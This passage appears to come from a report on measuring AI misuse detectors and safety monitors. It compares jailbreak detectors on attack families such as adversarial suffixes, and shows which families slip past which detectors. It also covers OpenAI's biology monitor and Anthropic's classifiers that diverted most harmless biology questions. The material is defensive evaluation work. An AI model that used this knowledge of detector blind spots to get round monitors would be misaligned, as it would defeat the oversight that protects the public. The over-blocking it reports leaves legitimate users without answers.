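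| DrAttack (split requests) | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a model) | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Mean of all 12 families | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

On Llama-2, AUROC is higher for SAA than for DrAttack, but recall is only about a fifth as high. The attacks that are missed also vary by model. On Mistral, MTK detects all SAA attacks but misses most AutoDAN attacks, which it detects well on the other three models.

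The 500 SAA prompts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the suffix. This may be partly why their scores are so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts, each with a different request. MTK's recall was again very low on Llama-2 (11.2%), Llama-3 (0.7%) and Vicuna (1.8%). Removing the suffixes raised it to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffixes caused most of the misses on those models. On Vicuna, recall rose only to 6.7%.

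### The argument's origin in privacy research

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues and the Apple study of reasoning described below both cite this paper. *Membership inference* is a privacy attack in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers used to judge these attacks by accuracy or AUROC.

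Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. Conversely, a real attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time but had zero recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They argued that AUROC doesn't solve the problem because it averages over false-positive rates at which no one would use the attack. They recommended plotting the whole curve on a logarithmic scale, which enlarges the low end, and optionally reporting recall at one low rate, such as 0.1%.

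The approach predates their work, and they describe it as typical in many areas of computer security. It has since become standard in membership-inference research, where *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUROC as supplementary.

This argument only partly carries over from membership inference to misuse detectors. In membership inference, the attacker runs the classifier and needs only a few confident hits to succeed. The deployer of a misuse detector needs few false alarms because nearly all users are harmless, but also needs high recall on every attack family because the attacker chooses which one to use. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over families, therefore accounts for false alarms but can still hide a family that the detector misses.

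### Comparing detectors by their averages

MTK on Llama-3 has the highest mean AUROC in the study, at 0.962. At the 1% budget, the highest mean recall for any internal detector on any model is 41.6%, achieved by the linear probe. The table shows results for all five detectors on Llama-3.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean recall at 1% | Mean recall at 5% | AUROC for SAA | SAA recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
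| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 0.586 | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% | 0.090 | 0.0% |

A deployer who chose by AUROC would pick MTK, which has less than half the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate but higher recall at 5%. The choice depends on how many false alarms the deployer can accept, which AUROC doesn't take into account.

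The probe and MTK miss SAA for different reasons. The probe's AUROC for the family is 0.586, little better than guessing, so no useful threshold separates these attacks from harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure. MTK mostly ranks the attacks correctly but scores them just too low to be flagged, which they call an operating-point failure. Publishing AUROC for each family would reveal the probe's ranking failure but not MTK's operating-point failure.

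Windowed perplexity has such a poor mean AUROC that most teams would discard it early, yet it catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-alarm rate. It does so because the SAA suffixes are such improbable text. Running it alongside MTK would catch the SAA prompts that MTK misses on those models, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate, at worst to the sum of the two detectors' rates.

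The means are macro-averages across twelve attack families, so 19 persuasion prompts count as much as 500 SAA prompts, and three of the families are versions of the same persuasion technique. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt HiddenDetect, as well as GradSafe on three models, and they warn against using their results to rank detectors.

### A threshold that fails on real users' prompts

Everything so far assumes that the operator set the threshold on prompts like those the detector will screen in use, but developers often have only curated prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set a second group of thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training chatbots, again aiming for a 5% false positive rate.

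MTK flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts and caught 92.9% of one suffix attack on Llama-2, close to the 95% its developers had reported. With the same thresholds, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the model. The other detectors had similar trouble. The Dolly thresholds flagged more than 5% of real chats from WildChat in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

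Some of this could be chance, as a 5% threshold from 200 prompts depends on the ten highest scores. The researchers calculated that chance could plausibly push the rate to about 9%, but most of the results are above that. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat did better than those from Dolly, so sample size isn't the main cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. A more specific explanation for MTK and the probe is that their reference data already include Dolly prompts, which makes other Dolly prompts look unusually ordinary and lowers the threshold.

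A low threshold also inflates recall. With the threshold set on Dolly, the linear probe on Llama-2 catches 95.4% of attacks on average, but it flags 19.8% of ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, its mean recall is 70.5%. Reporting the 95.4% recall alongside the intended 5% false-positive rate would overstate how well the detector works on real users' prompts.

It would be unfair to conclude that MTK's developers made this mistake in their main comparison, which used ToxicChat prompts. Their published code omits the step that sets the threshold, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not reproduce it exactly.

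"Recall at 1%" also depends on how the threshold was chosen. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, picks the threshold that flags exactly 1% of the harmless texts in its own test. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a deployer has to choose a threshold in advance. A careful report gives both the intended false-positive rate and the rate measured on separate prompts.

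Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date when the developer updates the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested probes in 18 cases, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. In the worst case, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006. In another, an update from one version of Mistral's chat model to the next cut false positives to about a twentieth of their former level and halved recall, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when an update raises or lowers them all by the same amount. In the nine cases where the researchers first tried a repair, they only had to score stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold to bring false positives back to about 1%.

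### Better coverage of one family at the expense of others

MTK's scores depend on its bank of reference prompts, so an obvious way to fix its weakness on SAA is to add examples of similar attacks to the bank. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They repeated each version with three banks, retraining the scoring algorithm and resetting the 5% threshold each time.

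| Model | SAA recall, original bank | SAA recall, SAA-like references | Other families, original bank | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

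On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change raised SAA recall from almost nothing to 100% but lowered recall on the other eleven families by 6 to 7 points on average. The control had almost no effect on these two models, so the loss comes from the new references rather than the swap itself. On Llama-2, the control did as much damage as the SAA-like references, so there is no evidence of a trade-off on that model. On Mistral, the change made everything worse, and recall on the other families fell to 9.5%.

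MTK probably misses SAA prompts because, on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, they have fewer malicious references close to them than ordinary harmless prompts do, so MTK rates them as more normal. Adding references that resemble SAA presumably fixes this, but it also changes the scores of all other prompts, including harmless ones, and a single threshold has to work for every attack family.

Whether the extra SAA coverage is worth the loss depends on which attacks the deployer expects. A developer who tracked only mean AUROC might not notice this tradeoff. When the researchers redrew the random bank for Mistral and changed nothing else, SAA recall ranged from 0% to 100%. They caution that variation between banks does not always exceed the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, but a range this wide makes a single bank's result nearly useless for that family.

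The released version of MTK fixes the bank with a random seed for each model. Among 50 runs with different seeds, the chosen seed ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why. The published averages are close to the best MTK can do, and a deployer who builds a new bank should expect somewhat lower ones.

### Old models, published attacks and doubtful harm

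All four language models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are far weaker than the models companies now deploy. Detectors that read internal signals may behave differently on larger models, but there are signs that the difficulty with new kinds of prompt persists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests detectors of cyber misuse for Google's models, reports that such prompts remain a hard problem for both probes and language models used as classifiers.

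The study also leaves out specialised guard models such as Qwen3Guard, so its recall figures don't show what share of attacks those models would catch. The limit on what AUROC can guarantee still applies to them, because it follows from how AUROC is calculated.

The attack prompts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to the detector would probably get more through. But many of the missed prompts might have done little harm. The researchers checked 40 answers that HarmBench, a standard test of harmful outputs, had labelled harmful, and judged only 3 actionable. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

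### Reporting a stretch of the curve

Replacing AUROC with recall at one false-positive rate creates a new problem, because recall can depend heavily on the rate chosen. On Llama-2, MTK catches 11.4% of SAA prompts at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. At the higher rate, it catches 443 more attacks, while false alarms on the 500 harmless test prompts rise from 27 to 38.

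A rate of about 5%, measured on 500 prompts, has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, and the choice of prompts for setting the threshold adds further uncertainty. Another team could repeat the test correctly with new prompts, end up slightly further along the curve, and report a much higher recall. The failure on Llama-3 is more stable. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish such misses from ones that depend on small changes in the threshold, a difference that a single number per family doesn't show.

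A deployer who knew about the jump in recall might well accept a false alarm rate of 7.6% from a first-stage detector. But if flags led straight to refusal, even 5.4% would be too high, and the deployer would need another detector for this attack family.

A *partial AUROC* summarises the low end of the ROC curve by averaging recall over, say, false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. *LeakBoost* uses one alongside recall at fixed false-positive rates. A partial AUROC is more stable than recall at a single rate, but very different curves can have the same average. A detector with 50% recall throughout that range gets 0.5, and so does one that catches nothing below a 5% false-positive rate and everything above it. It seems better to print the curve itself for each important attack family, or at least recall at four or five false-positive rates on either side of the intended one.

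F1 is little help in choosing the threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, varied the threshold across its full range and found that F1 was nearly flat over a wide part of it. It also found that the detectors scored some harmless texts about security as near-certain attacks. Raising the threshold would do little to prevent such errors.

### When reasoning makes a detector worse

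Wrong answers given with near certainty are also the main problem with detectors that reason before they answer. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, then ran it with and without a written chain of reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised average accuracy over nine test sets from 76.9% to 80.6%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, it cut recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

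| False-positive rate | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

The accuracy figure comes from the default threshold of 0.5, where the reasoning version flags 15.3% of harmless items, too high a rate for most products. AUROC also fell in this test, from 0.884 to 0.855, which would have been some warning. But for Lynx-8B, a model that detects whether an answer departs from its source documents, reasoning raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.876 even though recall at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 46.5% to 35.4%. At a 5% false positive rate, the reasoning version was slightly ahead, so the better choice again depends on the false positive rate at which the product operates.

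Chegini and colleagues traced the effect to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each word and measured the model's probability that the text was unsafe. For one harmless prompt, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on, and on average it also rose in other false alarms. Reasoning improves accuracy by correcting many mistakes, but the remaining ones get extreme scores. If 2% of harmless prompts get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags something will flag all of them, so the operator cannot lower the false alarm rate to 1% without switching the detector off.

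*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning detector close to this extreme. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) are at zero or one, and it keeps only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. A general-purpose model that answers just 1 or 0, as in BELLS-O, has the same limitation unless the operator can read the probabilities behind the answer. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. When Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero on several test sets.

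Reasoning sometimes improves recall at low false-positive rates. On questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without it, because it raised so few false alarms on those questions to begin with. Averaging the scores from both modes raised recall on the Covid questions to 79.2%. On the safety tests, averaging mostly brought recall back to about the level without reasoning, so a deployer would run the model twice for little gain at the 1% rate. Stronger models than those in the study may make fewer confident mistakes and lose less recall when they reason.

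### How many harmless prompts a low rate requires

A claim about recall at a very low false-positive rate is only as good as the measurement of that rate. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, which does not mean that its rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

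(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*, which is used in drug safety: if a trial of n patients finds no cases of a side effect, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. For Qwen3Guard, the bound is 3/300, so the detector could still wrongly flag up to 1% of prompts.

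To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. If there are a few false alarms, the tester needs many more prompts.

| False alarms in the test | Prompts needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 | 9,490 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 12,590 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 15,510 |

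In practice, 6,000 prompts is a minimum. A detector with a true rate of 0.04% would meet the target, but it would raise 2.4 false alarms on average in 6,000 prompts and have only about a 9% chance of raising none. The prompts also have to differ from one another and resemble the product's real traffic, since testing on 6,000 Dolly instructions would establish a low rate only for Dolly instructions.

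*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A company that wants to promise a rate below 0.05% to its biology students or its Turkish-speaking users would need 6,000 clean prompts from each group. The same calculation applies to missed attacks. TAP, one of the rewriting attacks in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, has 50 prompts, so a detector that caught all of them could still miss 6% of such attacks.

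## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor: precision when misuse is rare

A detector can have a false-positive rate of 0.05% and still be wrong about most of what it flags. This happens whenever false alarms on harmless traffic outnumber the harmful items it catches, which is likely if misuse is rare. Test sets usually hide the problem because they contain a higher share of harmful examples than real traffic does. OpenAI's safeguard for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and operates websites for the user, is a good case study because OpenAI published both precision and recall.

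### The two stages

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as possibly able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence of this. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that screens all of the product's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first identifies text about biology. A reasoning model then assigns that text to a category of biological risk, which determines whether the user may see it.

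The most serious category is weaponisation, such as help with evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The second is high-risk dual-use biology, which covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent. General scientific explanations fall into a low-risk category. The monitor has to catch the first two, and the second includes much legitimate work on vaccines and drugs. A correct flag therefore identifies content of a kind OpenAI restricts, whether or not the user is planning an attack.

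### What the published figures measure

OpenAI gives these results for the two stages.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell weaponisation and high-risk dual-use content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

The two rows come from very different test sets. For the topic classifier, OpenAI used prompts and answers that imitate production traffic, with synthetic labels, and chose a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95. Because the mix resembles real use, the precision should roughly carry over to deployment, where about a quarter of what the classifier passes on would be unrelated to biology. These errors do little harm because they only lead to a second check.

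OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test set hard, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example. The monitor's recall of 0.838 on this set probably understates how well it does on ordinary harmful requests. Three months earlier, OpenAI had introduced a similar monitor for two other models, o3 and o4-mini. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI adiciona filtro de ameaças aos seus modelos mais inteligentes* (2025), those models declined 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test. The two tests were too different for the drop from 98.7% to 83.8% to show that the newer monitor was worse.

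A harmful exchange has to trip both stages before the monitor blocks it, so it is tempting to multiply the two recalls:

0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804

This seems to imply that the system misses about 20% of harmful content, but the two recalls don't apply to the same items, or to the ones that matter in deployment. Multiplying them is a smaller source of error. If both recalls applied to the same harmful items, the share caught by both stages would be between 79.8% and 83.8%, however much their misses overlapped.

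The 0.960 figure covers biology of every kind, most of it harmless. A request that names a dangerous pathogen is presumably easier to recognise as biology than the average biology text, and one that disguises its subject is presumably harder. The 0.838 figure comes from examples that OpenAI picked partly because an earlier monitor had failed on them. The monitor also gets several chances to catch the same exchange, and the model often refuses by itself. Without the monitor, the model responded safely to 87.9% of the hardest prompts from expert testers and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic.

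These points mostly suggest a miss rate below 20%, but attackers can also try again. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI acknowledged its 98.7% figure didn't account for users who rephrase a request after a block. If each new attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once 48% of the time. We can't tell from the published recalls whether the deployed system misses more or less than 20% of harmful content.

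### How the base rate determines precision

Precision is harder still to carry over from a test to real use, because it depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector screens N items, of which a share b is harmful. With a recall of r, it flags brN harmful items. With a false-positive rate of f, it also flags (1 − b)fN harmless ones. Precision is the harmful share of all these flags, and N cancels out:

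Precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, 10 million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision is 90 / 10,090, or 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.9%.

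The next table keeps recall at 0.90 and varies the other two quantities.

| Base rate | Precision at a false-positive rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 8 in 100 | 88.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When misuse is rare, better recall barely improves precision. Catching all 100 harmful conversations in the example would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. By the rule of three, a tester would need more than 330,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms to show a rate that low.

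Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about intrusion detection, the automatic search for attacks on computer systems. Attacks leave traces in only a tiny fraction of the events that a detector examines, so Axelsson concluded that how well it suppresses false alarms limits its usefulness more than how well it recognises attacks. The underlying mistake is to judge a result without considering how common the condition is. Psychologists had studied this mistake earlier, and they call it the base-rate fallacy.

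### Working back from precision to false alarms

The formula also works in reverse. A reader who knows a test's precision p, its recall and the share of harmful items in the test set can recover the false-positive rate:

f = r × (1 − p) / p × b / (1 − b)

For OpenAI's reasoning monitor, the first part is 0.838 × 0.353 / 0.647 = 0.457. The second part depends on the makeup of the test set, but OpenAI doesn't report the set's size or its share of harmful items.

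| Share of the test set that is harmful | False-positive rate implied by the published figures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The published recall, precision and F1 only loosely constrain the monitor's false-positive rate. They imply that at most about 69% of the set was harmful, since a larger share would require a false-positive rate above 100%. Within that limit, the same figures could describe a monitor that flags nearly half of the harmless examples or one that flags 1 in 200.

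Even the correct row of the table would apply only to the hard set. Many of its harmless examples sit close to the policy's boundary, and a monitor that often gets those wrong may still almost never flag a question about photosynthesis. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 texts reaching the monitor in deployment is harmful. The published 64.7% would be compatible with a precision of 0.2%, if the false-positive rate were 46%, and with a precision of 46%, if the rate on everyday biology were 0.1%.

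A better practice is to state the base rate along with the precision, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does. This benchmark tests whether a monitor can predict an AI agent's unethical act from its early, innocent-looking steps. Its 1,000 action sequences come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, but it reports the precision expected if only 8% of cases were unethical. Of the seven models compared at that rate, Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, misses the smallest share of unethical sequences, 13.9%, but its precision is only 34.9%.

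Because the base rate is known, readers can use that result to calculate precision at other base rates. Gemma's false-positive rate is about 14%, so its precision would be 86% if half the cases were unethical but 0.6% if 1 in 1,000 were. GPT-5.4 has a precision of 1.000 in the same comparison, but that could also fall at a lower base rate. The test had at most 1,000 harmless sequences, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% could easily have gone unnoticed. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that rate would reduce precision to about 0.2%.

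### How rare harmful use is

Published estimates of the base rate are few and measure different things. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8%, the approximate share of malicious queries in collections of real users' chats, and says in a footnote that this is only a proxy for how often agents misbehave. At an 8% base rate, a false-positive rate of 1% lowers precision only slightly.

OpenAI's forecasts are far lower. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and used an automatic labeller to look for policy violations. They predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns would break harassment rules and about 70 in 100,000 would contain disallowed sexual content. These figures count only answers that violate policy, so they leave out harmful requests that the model refuses, and they cover only text conversations from users who let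 OpenAI use their data. They also don't cover biological weapons, which are presumably a much rarer subject than harassment.

The base-rate problem also affects the measurement of such low rates. The rate measured by an automatic labeller is br + (1 − b)f, which includes its false alarms. If it wrongly marked 5 in 100,000 harmless turns as harassment, more than half of the 8.6 would be errors. OpenAI warns that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviour. People would have to check a sample of the flagged turns to correct for this, and a sample of the unflagged turns to find what the labeller misses.

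The base rate also differs between products and changes over time. A widely shared jailbreak could raise it suddenly. A deployer without a good estimate can still calculate precision at several plausible base rates, as in the table above.

### When low precision is acceptable

Whether a precision of 0.9% is too low depends on what happens after a flag. If the only result is a blocked answer, the detector in the example inconveniences users in 0.1% of conversations. Many companies would accept that to stop 90 attempts at serious harm. OpenAI made a similar choice when it favoured recall over precision and accepted that its monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

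If a human reviewer takes five minutes to read each flagged conversation, the 10,090 flags would take about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for each harmful conversation found. If the 10 million conversations were a single day's traffic, the company would need about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would probably need training in biology. They would see about 111 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so they could easily miss a harmful one. Banning accounts without any review would be indefensible, since mistaken bans would outnumber correct ones by the same ratio.

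#### A cascade raises the base rate

In a cascade, a detector that needs little compute passes suspicious items to a more accurate one, which then has fewer items to check. Suppose that 5% of the 10 million conversations concern biology, including all 100 harmful ones. With the published recall and precision, OpenAI's topic classifier would pass on about 651,000 conversations. If it recognised harmful biology as reliably as other biology, 96 of them would be harmful. The base rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 6,800 before the second stage ran.

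A second stage with a recall of 0.838 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would then flag 80 harmful conversations and about 650 harmless ones, for a precision of 11%. The single detector caught 90 harmful conversations but raised 10,000 false alarms. The cascade's advantage depends on the second stage being accurate on the conversations the first stage passes on, which are harder to classify than the rest of the traffic. If the second stage's false-positive rate on biology conversations were 1%, precision would fall back to 1.2%.

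As in Anthropic's two-stage system, false alarms at the first stage can do little harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, has an additional layer of classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. When one of them reacts, OpenAI pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes, so a false alarm at the first stage causes only a short wait for the user.

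#### Pooling evidence over an account

Flags on single conversations can also add up to evidence about an account. This fits OpenAI's view that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. Counting accounts instead of conversations changes the base rate of misuse as well as the unit being measured.

Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 200,000 accounts with 50 conversations each, and the 100 harmful ones come from five of those accounts, with 20 each. The base rate is now 1 in 40,000 accounts. If the company uses the same detector as before but reviews an account only after three flags, all five harmful accounts are practically certain to be reviewed. A harmless account, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each of its 50 conversations, has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of reaching three flags. The company would expect to review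 about four harmless accounts, so more than half of its reviews would find real misuse.

That calculation assumes that false alarms fall on users at random, but a virologist will set off the detector far more often than someone asking for recipes. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to biologists, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their conversations but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but 888 of the biologists would now reach three flags.

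| | Single conversations | Accounts, false alarms spread evenly | Accounts, false alarms concentrated on biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless, flagged | 10,000 | 3.8 | 889 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 57% | 0.6% |

Pooling works well only if harmless users' false alarms are nearly independent of one another, which an average false-positive rate doesn't measure. A deployer would have to count the flags that harmless accounts accumulate, especially the accounts of people who work in biology.

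Pooling also works only when someone misuses the model repeatedly under one identity. If the 100 harmful conversations came from 100 different accounts, the three-flag rule would catch almost none of them. OpenAI says it takes measures against people who return under new accounts. A related problem is that when a firm builds a product on OpenAI's models, all its customers may reach OpenAI through one account. The *GPT-5* system card introduced an optional identifier that lets a developer mark which end user sent each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

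Outside testers found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards around GPT-5. OpenAI argued that developing it would in practice have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. This is plausible for whoever develops a jailbreak, but someone who gets a finished one from elsewhere would not trigger the flags raised during development.

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its enforcement process by running two days of traffic from *red teamers*, people hired to attack the system, through its automated and human review. Every active red teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging evidence of account-level recall, but the test can't measure precision because every account in it belonged to someone trying to misuse the model.

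OpenAI lists steps milder than a ban for accounts that cross a risk threshold, including closer monitoring, stricter blocking and an invitation to apply for a programme that gives vetted researchers wider access. A company can take these steps on weaker evidence than a ban would require, but it would still want to know how many harmless users they affect.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI reprinted the figures for both stages in the GPT-5 system card without running new tests, because the same two models were screening GPT-5's traffic. By July 2026, it had switched to reporting the recall of the whole cascade, which now covers cyber offences as well as biology. It reports no precision, F1 or false-positive rate for GPT-5.6.

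| GPT-5.6 monitor | Overall recall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

Testing the stages together is better than multiplying recalls from unrelated test sets. The results also suggest that the monitor's misses on prompts and answers overlap. If "overall" means flagging the prompt, the answer or both, independent misses would give an overall recall of 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, and for cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raises recall by less than a percentage point.

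These recalls aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the new test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. The table no longer reports precision, so readers have no figure at all for the monitor's false alarms, although the old precision figure couldn't be interpreted without knowing the make-up of the test set. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Without a false-positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase is misuse and how much is ordinary security work.

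OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an outside test that comes closer to what a deployer needs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured how often the model and its safeguards together refused harmful and harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign requests it refused, also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

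With both rates, a reader can estimate how each system would perform at a given base rate. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, Astra would stop 83 harmful requests and about 4,700 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol would stop 66 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 6.2%. Astra, the newer system, would therefore catch 17 more harmful requests but raise roughly 3,700 more false alarms. The benign requests in a biosecurity test are probably harder to tell from harmful ones than everyday questions are, so both systems should raise fewer false alarms on a general chatbot's traffic. On a laboratory's traffic, the rates could be close to those in the test.

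## Claude Fable 5's classifiers: who bears the false alarms and what they cost

The average false alarm rate can be low even when a small group of users gets most of the false alarms. Claude Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but they blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic changed them several times in the following months. In its announcements, Anthropic wrote much more about false alarms than about the harmful requests that get through.

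### The launch in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's launch post describes classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

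Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, so it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. The model could, for example, predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

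When a classifier raised a flag, the web, desktop and mobile apps switched to Opus automatically, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason unless they had set up a fallback. The same false alarm could therefore give an app user a somewhat weaker answer and a developer's customer no answer.

Independent testers found higher rates than 5%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, saw a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, a testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because each tester used a different mix of subjects.

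Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from 2nd to 94th. Opus 4.8 had evidently supplied the right answer to more than a third of those questions.

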